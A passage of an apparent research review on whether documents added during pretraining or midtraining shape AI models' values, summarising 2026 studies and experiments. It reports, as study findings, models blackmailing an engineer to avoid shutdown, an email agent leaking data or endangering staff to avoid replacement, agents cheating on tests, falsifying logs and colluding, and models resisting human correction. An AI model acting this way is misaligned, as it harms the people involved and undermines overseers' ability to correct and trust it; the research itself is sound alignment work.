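The researchers tested the assistants on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The early version made the risky choice less often than the vanilla version, by 18 percentage points at the large scale and about 2 at the small scale. The late version showed no such improvement at either scale.

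The large early version scored 67% on a four-option multiple-choice test of the constitution's own principles, and the vanilla version scored 55%. Early reflections also clearly improved scores on this test at the small scale.

The increase from 2 to 18 points is encouraging for using the method on much larger models, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The larger models were also trained on five times as much text and had a different design, and each result comes from one training run. The smaller models may have been too weak to apply general principles to a complicated dilemma.

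Reflections also changed which values the large models favoured most. The researchers ranked 16 values by how often each model favoured them in dilemmas that set values against each other. Truthfulness and justice came highest for the two versions with early reflections. Learning and creativity came highest for all the others, although the constitution mentions neither. For pairs of values that the constitution seems to rank, these two versions matched its order 75% and 65% of the time, and the others about 30% of the time. With only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance, although the gap between the two groups is large.

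The exception was dilemmas about whether an AI system should accept correction from humans, where the vanilla version behaved best. An assistant with stronger values of its own might be more willing to resist changes to them, though the result doesn't establish that this is the reason. This exception could matter more than the average to a developer who cares most about keeping control of a model.

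When asked for a letter on the constitution test, the small assistants chose the first option about 95% of the time, regardless of its content. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the answers across different orders of the options, which cancels out the preference for a position. This indirect measurement can reveal a real difference in the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would answer freely.

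In further tests at the small scale, neither short summaries of the documents nor third-person reflections had much effect on the constitution score. Better text alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, and writing from the assistant's own point of view seems to have been important.

### Two different filters

The filtered version in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did no better than the vanilla version on the large-scale dilemmas, whereas filtering helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The filter in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* targeted harmful text of any kind, while the one used by Tice and colleagues targeted text about AI. A model may well learn nothing about how AI assistants behave from a page of insults between people, in which case removing that page would not change the model's choices as an assistant.

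The classifier behind the harmful-text filter was also inaccurate. When a stronger model checked documents with the worst rating, it gave only about 3% of them the same rating and rated 61% benign. The filter therefore removed a lot of harmless text, and nobody measured how much harmful text it missed, so its failure is weak evidence that a more accurate filter would also fail.

### Matching the post-training to the persona

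Before post-training, the large early version made the risky choice only 2.8 points less often than the vanilla version. Most of the 18-point gap appeared afterwards, although both versions were post-trained on the same conversations. One reason may be that the earlier test used plain text without the assistant's marker, so the prompt may not have triggered the persona that the reflections had created.

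The style of the conversations also mattered. When Minder and colleagues kept the same prompts but used the original answers from public datasets, the early version lost its advantage on the dilemmas. It needed answers that resembled the reflections. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference by itself. The researchers call this connection *persona binding*, meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to the character prepared in pretraining.

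One experiment shows that what a model learns in pretraining can carry over to the finished assistant. The researchers removed every training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the finished assistant prompts to which that article applied. The vanilla version never cited the missing article, but the early version cited it at 21% of its normal rate, averaged across five such articles. The early version could only have learned about those articles from the reflections in pretraining.

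Adding more safety conversations to post-training did not have the same effect as early reflections. As the share of these conversations rose from none to 60%, the assistants became better at refusing harmful requests, with most of the gain reached at 5%, but their choices on the dilemmas and the constitution test barely changed. The versions with early reflections stayed ahead at every share. Their advantage in values also largely remained after they lost their refusals, so values and refusals seem to be at least partly separate.

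These safety conversations mostly taught the assistant how to handle harmful requests. Conversations about the dilemmas themselves might have worked better, both here and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Neither study included reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training for the strongest models.

### Early or late

If documents added late in training work as well as early ones, a developer can improve an existing base model and try several versions cheaply. Otherwise, the developer has to prepare the documents before an expensive pretraining run begins.

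Tice and colleagues conclude that late documents provide most of the benefit. Without a system prompt, their good examples gave these rates of bad choices on the article questions:

| When the good examples appeared | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout training | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 15% |

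Minder and colleagues conclude that values have to be present from the start. In their large models, the late version did about 19 points worse than the early one on the dilemmas, but it was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

In a third study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60%, but with a search method that avoids harmful continuations, starting at the beginning worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the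 study doesn't isolate timing either, and it measured responses to harmful requests rather than values.

The first two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the table above, the late models did best before post-training but worsened the most during it. Their rate of bad choices rose by 18 points for the midtraining model and 14 for the model with the extra billion tokens, compared with 4 for the model with good examples throughout. This fits *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports that two training recipes can look equally good when a model has just learned a capability but diverge a lot after further training. The effects of early content may be harder to see at first but last longer.

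A difference in the amount of data partly weakens this evidence for early training. The model given good examples throughout had about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the models given them late, so its better durability could come from the extra data. Minder and colleagues used the same reflections in their early and late versions, so theirs is the fairer comparison of timing.

Their comparison has a different weakness, which is that the early and late versions differed in more than timing. The early version learned to predict each document and its reflection together. The late version had already learned from the documents, and in the final stage it learned to predict only the reflections, with the documents as context. This difference may explain part of the late version's failure, because a small-scale early version that did not learn to predict the harmful documents scored close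 to the vanilla version on the constitution test.

The kind of content probably matters too. A document about an AI system that refuses to deceive its developers closely resembles a question about whether to deceive them, so a model could learn that association quickly, even at the end of training. A reflection on a fraudulent web page is much less similar to a dilemma about a drug trial, and a model may need to see the same values in many contexts before it applies them to a new one. In line with this, late reflections were enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which the post-training conversations also taught directly.

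Model size is a less convincing explanation. The advantage of early reflections grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, but Tice and colleagues found that late examples were still effective in models more than twice that size.

Researchers could settle the dispute by training versions of one network on both kinds of content, keeping the number of synthetic tokens and the way they are learned the same in every version. Each kind would appear throughout training in one version and only in the last tenth in another. The researchers would then post-train the models on both matching and ordinary conversations, and test every model on both sets of questions before post-training, after it and after further training. At least the most important comparisons would need several random seeds.

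Such an experiment should also include models that receive the documents only in the first half of pretraining. In all three studies, models that received the documents or reflections early also received them until the end, so the effect of early exposure can't be separated from that of recent exposure. If early exposure changes how a model learns from later text, these models should keep most of the benefit. If the benefit depends mainly on recent text, it should fade by the end of pretraining.

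## Value documents added late, tested after further training

Between March and June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported on whether documents added after pretraining improve a model's values. All three groups tested models close to commercial ones and reached different conclusions.

### Good and bad examples before reasoning training

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about badly behaved systems, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, first on worked examples and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it might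 have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the documents.

The seven chat tests were less similar to the documents. One had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations of a kind that tends to produce deception, and another gave it a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The model with good examples and the model with bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The model with good examples did better on the blackmail test, but the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs.

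OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. Some gave the model opportunities to break rules secretly, and others set programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model with good examples was the best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

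Surprisingly, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the third model on every chat test. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents of either kind make possible failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that a model given bad examples throughout training behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. But OpenAI's third model had no extra text, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from text about AI or from additional training on any text.

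OpenAI also notes that the documents might have made the models better at recognising tests, rather than better behaved. The negative result is limited because OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and the 340 million tokens may have been too few or added too late.

### Where safety training has gaps

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known failure in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models, placed in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper considers three possible causes. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

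They think the behaviour was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations with a user and did not include tool use. In the blackmail scenario, however, the model acts on its own and discovers compromising information in a company's emails. They suggest the model treats this prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would.

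To test this, they changed the name of the AI character in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the character was called Claude than when it had a random name. The result suggests that safety training had improved the Claude character more than AI characters in general. But misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

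The evidence against the other two causes is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even in a model that had seen no value documents. But that run used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence on whether training in other skills encourages blackmail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning trained other skills, and scores improved on every chat test except blackmail, so such training could still be part of the cause.

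### Stories and a constitution

If the prior causes the misbehaviour, changing it should reduce the misbehaviour even when post-training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues had a pretrained model write stories about an AI that acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by general chat examples. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chat examples when both were tested on *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model with an apparent opportunity to do something unethical.

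A larger collection combined stories with documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the rate was still falling as the collection approached 350 million tokens.

Some of the stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly and setting healthy boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

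A model could also learn to recite the constitution without adopting its values. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the documents did more than teach facts. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully taken on the Claude persona, and they saw the same difference in the finished Claude Opus 4.5.

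Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The benefits of the earlier training persisted, and behaviour continued to improve. The reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

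They also found that conversations could be very effective. At first they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. More examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

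Another set of conversations was as effective as the larger set of honeypot examples, with only 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A model can therefore learn principles from conversations as well as from documents, and apply them to new situations, provided that the conversations explain the principles well.

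### One set of examples, two different values

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive, and documents can help determine which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, documents that set out how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

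The researchers trained two copies of a base model with 8 billion weights, each on synthetic documents about a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy gave more pro-American answers on economic and cultural questions. Models given the documents and general chat training, but not the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly, so the cheese conversations helped to strengthen them.

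The Bayesian version of persona selection explains why this should work. If both characters would give the same answers about cheese, the fine-tuning examples don't favour either:

P(thrifty | examples) / P(patriotic | examples) = P(thrifty) / P(patriotic)

The ratio on the right comes from earlier training, and the documents change it. On this account, the documents should have the most influence when later examples are ambiguous, and much less when those examples clearly favour one character.

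Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It could leak private data or put an employee in danger to prevent this. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The chat examples were short conversations that followed the spec. The rates of misbehaviour were:

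| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The agent's task was very different from the short conversations, so this is a substantial improvement in a new setting. But the spec directly addressed the motive the test was designed to provoke, so the result doesn't show that documents about self-preservation would also prevent, for instance, cheating on a programming task.

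Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times less chat data to match models that weren't. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chat examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples that included written reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents. Both versions then showed almost no misbehaviour, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. The documents may be most useful when a developer doesn't have enough good examples, which is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' account of gaps in safety training.

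The reasons given in a spec also affected how models applied its rules. Li and colleagues compared a five-rule spec with one that added explanations and another that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% with explanations.

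### Traits in Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a document describing the traits they wanted and generated two kinds of training data from it. The first was blog posts, emails, research papers and discussion threads about a Gemini with these traits, and the second was conversations in which the assistant displayed the traits without mentioning the document.

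The four tests differed from the training data. In one, the model played a therapist, and another model played a client who tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to make the model violate one of its traits. The other two tested whether the model would break rules under pressure to perform, and whether it would take harmful actions when its goals or autonomy were threatened.

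The conversations improved results on all four tests, by varying amounts. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. Capability was mostly unchanged in the successful versions.

The researchers found documents hard to use. They worked for many weeks without a positive result, and the model often lost much of its general ability. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model helped, because training an existing assistant on documents could damage its chat skills. They also got better results from documents that showed what Gemini did and why, and from a description of the traits that explained when one trait should give way to another. But they did not test these choices separately.

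Knowledge of the traits also appeared before the behaviour. Early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Documents were much better than conversations at teaching this knowledge, so a quiz about values would have made early document training look more successful than it was.

In one early set of training conversations, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The researchers fixed this by having a language model search the data for patterns that occurred too often. Developers who add documents or conversations to teach a value may therefore also teach a habit that isn't obvious from any single example.

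### Why the laboratories' results differ

| | Documents | Whom they describe | Later training | Where documents helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scenarios with a good or bad choice | Various AI systems | Reasoning, no safety training | Similar questions, blackmail |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution and stories | Claude and other AI systems | Chat, then harmlessness | Honeypots, questions about values, automated audits |
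| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec | The model the spec governs | Chat that follows the spec | Email agent |
| Google DeepMind | Accounts of desired traits | Gemini | Chat that shows the traits | Most of four tests |

The amount of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, far more than the 14 million tokens of stories that helped at Anthropic.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Anthropic's best-known result concerns blackmail, and OpenAI's documents also helped on blackmail, where good examples worked better than bad ones. The laboratories therefore disagree less about this kind of scenario than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI based its negative conclusion on a wider range of tests, many of which have no equivalent in the other studies. No one has yet run all the laboratories' tests on the same set of models.

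The type of document probably matters too. OpenAI's documents each described a single choice, while the constitution documents described a character much more fully. Kutasov and colleagues compared several types of document about the constitution and found that those resembling ordinary pretraining text worked best. Their comparison did not include OpenAI's scenarios, so this explanation for the disagreement is untested.

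Documents may also work better when they describe the model's own character, since a model can't easily learn from stories about AI systems in general which of them it should resemble. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested a related idea with a model of 8 billion weights. Some of their documents linked compassion for animals to helpful and honest AI assistants, while others promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about assistants made the model more compassionate. This supports the idea that identity matters, but the comparison was between text about AI assistants and text that doesn't mention AI. No study has tested whether changing only the AI's name in the documents, from an unfamiliar one to Claude or Gemini, would produce the same benefit.

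### Tests of the later training

Later training is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared teaching a model compassion through documents with teaching it through questions and answers. At first, the model trained on documents scored 77% on their test and the other scored 40%. After training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples, both scored about 52%. The documents contained far more text about compassion than the conversations did, so the initial gap doesn't show that documents are a better format. But its disappearance shows that later training can erase the advantage of teaching a value through documents, even when the later examples don't oppose that value.

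Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted through post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their own result differed because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. This explanation is incomplete, because training on ordinary chat examples still greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which began with a base model. Reinforcement learning based on an AI system's ratings did not reduce it in the same way.

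In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) controlled the later examples more closely. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with fewer voyages that year. Others described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. A control model was trained on unrelated text.

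The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same crew. In another version, they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the two motives conflicted and the clerk chose profit. They tested the models on new conflicts. For the largest network, with 110 billion weights, the models followed the charter at these rates:

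| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

The ambiguous case reproduced the cheese result in a much larger model, and the conflicting examples nearly removed the effect. Using five times as many documents made little difference. Smaller models showed the same pattern, except one with 4 billion parameters, which the documents never influenced.

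The Bayesian account predicts this kind of reversal. Suppose a profit-seeking clerk is only twice as likely as a charter-following one to make each of the conflicting choices. Ten such choices would multiply the odds in favour of the profit-seeking clerk by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and the training data contained 164 of them. Many documents can therefore determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples and still have little influence once a few examples clearly favour one interpretation.

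Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could fill gaps in the examples. The charter had seven rules for choosing crews, but the fine-tuning examples, which now all favoured the charter, depended on only five. On cases that depended on the other two rules, documents about the whole charter raised the success rate from 19% to 53% in the largest network, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion weights. The models had therefore learned something about the missing rules from the documents, but they didn't apply those rules reliably.

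Many of the charter documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. Replacing these with general descriptions made the documents much less effective. In a 12-billion-weight network given ambiguous fine-tuning, unrelated text gave a charter-following rate of 22%. Charter documents with worked examples raised it to 65%, while those with descriptions alone raised it to 37%. Worked examples can't fully explain the laboratories' disagreement, though, because OpenAI's documents were also full of AI systems making specific choices.

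The training method also mattered. In another network, the researchers replaced the ambiguous fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same task. Without written reasoning, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only about 8 points more often than the control, and both usually chose profit. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew. OpenAI's result was similar, and its reinforcement learning also did not specifically reward the values in the documents. Anthropic's harmlessness training did reward similar values, which may be why the effects lasted there.

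This explanation is plausible but not established. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each version once, and choosing crews is much simpler than deciding whether to deceive a developer. Training settings may also matter a great deal. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that documents could influence which traits a model with 120 billion weights generalised from later training, but the result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion or 550 billion weights. A negative result from a single recipe, such as OpenAI's, could therefore be due to the recipe as well as the documents.

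The trading experiment also showed that a model's answers about its values can fail to predict its behaviour. The two charter-trained versions of the largest network were about equally accurate about the rules, and their answers favoured following rules over making a profit about equally often. Yet when they assigned crews, one followed the charter in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%.

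## Comparisons between existing models

Comparing existing models is cheap and lets researchers study much larger models than they could afford to pretrain, but the models usually differ in several ways that could each explain a difference in behaviour.

### The same text in different networks

Michaelov and colleagues came close to varying only the architecture. They trained 18 small models, six for each of three architectures, on the same web text in the same order. One was the transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, instead carry forward a running summary of the text. They also included published transformers with up to 12 billion weights, some trained on another corpus, and examined 1,418 checkpoints in total.

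They then tested how well three simple heuristics predict the probability that a model gives to a word in a sentence:

- *Frequency* is how common the word is overall.
- *N-gram probability* is how often the word follows the few words before it. The main analysis used the previous four.
- *Semantic similarity* is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, measured with word embeddings.

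For instance, after "she poured some milk into her", the word "time" does well only on frequency, while "coffee" does well on the other two. A regression combines the three:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(n-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity

The coefficients changed in the same order in all the models. Frequency dominated early in training, then n-gram probability became more important, and then the coefficients levelled off. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

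Early in training, when models rely mostly on frequency, the heuristics explained a peak of 86% to 98% of the variance in these predictions, depending on the model. That share then fell, especially in the largest models, but stayed above half. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 200 million weights and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so larger versions might diverge more.

Similar word predictions don't imply similar dispositions. The words that determine whether a character behaves well or badly are too rare to have much effect on a correlation over tens of thousands of ordinary words, just as they are too rare to have much effect on average loss. The test sentences also had no capitalised words after the first, so none of them mentioned "AI" mid-sentence.

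The study provides even less evidence about the effect of content. The heuristics worked about as well when the researchers took their word counts from the corpus that a model had not trained on as when they used the one it had.

### Models trained on old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) made a much larger change of corpus. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, according to *talkie 13b*, the page where talkie-lm distributes the models.

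Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all current models descend from the web, either directly or through text written by other models. Some apparent facts about language models in general may therefore be facts about the web. Asking a modern model to play someone from 1930 doesn't solve this, because its training data still includes later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) similarly distinguishes limits that come from training, such as talkie's, from those that come from role-play.

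The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. In another test, Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and modern models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. The old-text models did far worse but slowly improved with scale. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, given the code for a cipher that shifts each letter forward five places, talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

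This pattern fits the idea that quite different texts can teach similar basic skills, while knowledge depends on content. But the two corpora also differ in quality, because computers transcribed the old documents from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In a controlled test, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's disadvantage may therefore come from scanning errors. Training a second twin on web text with similar errors added would show how much.

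Levine and colleagues hope that old-text models will help explain the personas and dispositions of language models, and they warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources. However, they do not report testing the pair for values or personas.

Any such test should use the base models, because talkie's conversational version was trained partly with modern models. Its post-training began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its answers, and the last stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after the stage with a modern judge.

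*Chronologic* (2026), an outside test of writing style, found that talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. One likely reason is that talkie's corpus contains more text from its later decades, which makes its default style closer to theirs. The benchmark also found that every model showed some traces of a style common to language models. In talkie's case, these could come from Claude's role in post-training or from something that all such networks share.

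### What a model from 1913 shows about outlook

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern influence out of post-training. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In the example conversations for post-training, each answer could use only words from a particular historical passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". However, Claude wrote some of the questions.

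The model's knowledge largely matches its period. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less accurately than descriptions of earlier events, at 1.60 bits per byte compared with 1.24. When asked what a coach is, it described a vehicle drawn by two horses, and it explained "matches" without mentioning the kind people strike. For "train", it gave the railway meaning, which was already common by 1913.

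Luo and colleagues did not test the model's moral or political outlook, and say only that it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". That description is sensible because nearly 98% of the training text comes from books in Harvard's library, which represent the views of published authors better than those of the general population.

They also warn that values from after 1913 could have leaked into the model without anyone noticing. Leaked facts are easier to spot. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the library data dated every volume of a congressional journal to 1789, the year of the first. To detect leaked values, researchers would have to draw out specific opinions and judge whether someone in 1913 could have held them.

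The wording of a test can also favour models trained on text from one period. HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 of its items in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% on the rewritten items, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A values test written in modern English could similarly make an old-text model look confused or indifferent.

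A fair test of talkie and its twin could avoid both computers and modern phrasing. For example, a clerk might learn that his employer plans to dismiss him, then find a compromising letter in the employer's desk. This is close to the blackmail scenario that researchers use with modern assistants, but a reader in 1930 would understand it. Researchers could ask each model what the clerk would do, then ask the same question about a thinking machine in his position. Talkie has read almost nothing about AI systems, so it might describe the machine behaving like the clerk. If the twin described the machine behaving much worse than the clerk, modern writing about AI would be a likely cause.

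### Inherited values in reward models

Stronger evidence of inherited values comes from *reward models*, which score answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model, giving it a single score as output, and training it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The training fits the scores r to these choices using

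P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for ability. A reward model should therefore represent the preferences in its training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it also keeps some preferences of the language model that it started as.

The study covered ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 27 versions of this question and 27 that asked for the worst thing. The answers were grouped using a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", and *communion*, such as "love" and "family".

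Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were responding to the meaning of the question and did not just favour certain words. The difference was of medium size. The ten highest-scoring answers contained, on average:

| | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
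|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.3 |

Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among their top-scoring words, so they favour agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

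To find the origin of the difference, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two small language models, one Llama and one Gemma, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The same pattern appeared in the assistant versions and in the base models, so it was present before post-training.

They also compared the models over their whole shared vocabulary, using a standard result about reinforcement learning from a reward model. Ideally, the training changes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as follows:

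P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here β determines how strongly the training follows the reward. The formula also works in reverse. Given any two language models, researchers can calculate the reward that would turn one into the other, and it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. But a word that Llama gives a probability of one in a million and Gemma one in a billion would get a very large reward, although neither model would ever say it. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

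score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability in Gemma and q the probability in Llama. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap mostly grew with size. Since models of different sizes generally start from different random weights, chance in the initial weights is an unlikely explanation.

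The formula also shows how a bias could enter an assistant twice. Suppose a base model is three times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and a reward model built from the same base doubles those odds. The finished assistant would be six times as likely to answer "Love". Part of the post-training's apparent evidence about what people prefer would then come from the same pretraining, so it would not be independent. Christian and colleagues tested reward models, but did not test whether the bias carries over to a finished assistant.

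### How much preference data removes the bias

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data mattered little, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma on these two kinds of word. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the gap.

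This threshold does not apply to every model. A reward model based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap with the other two remained after training on the largest dataset. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues note that Murthy and colleagues (2026) separately found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear during this kind of training.

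The results fit the idea of a behavioural prior quite well. Preference data changes the prior, but a small amount leaves much of it in place. It is less clear what created the prior, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokenizer and training procedure as well as in corpus, and no experiment in the study changes only one of these. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the bias comes from pretraining, but only indirect evidence that it comes from the content of the pretraining text. Models with the same architecture, pretrained on different text about AI, provide a better test of the effect of content.

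### A regression over 106 models

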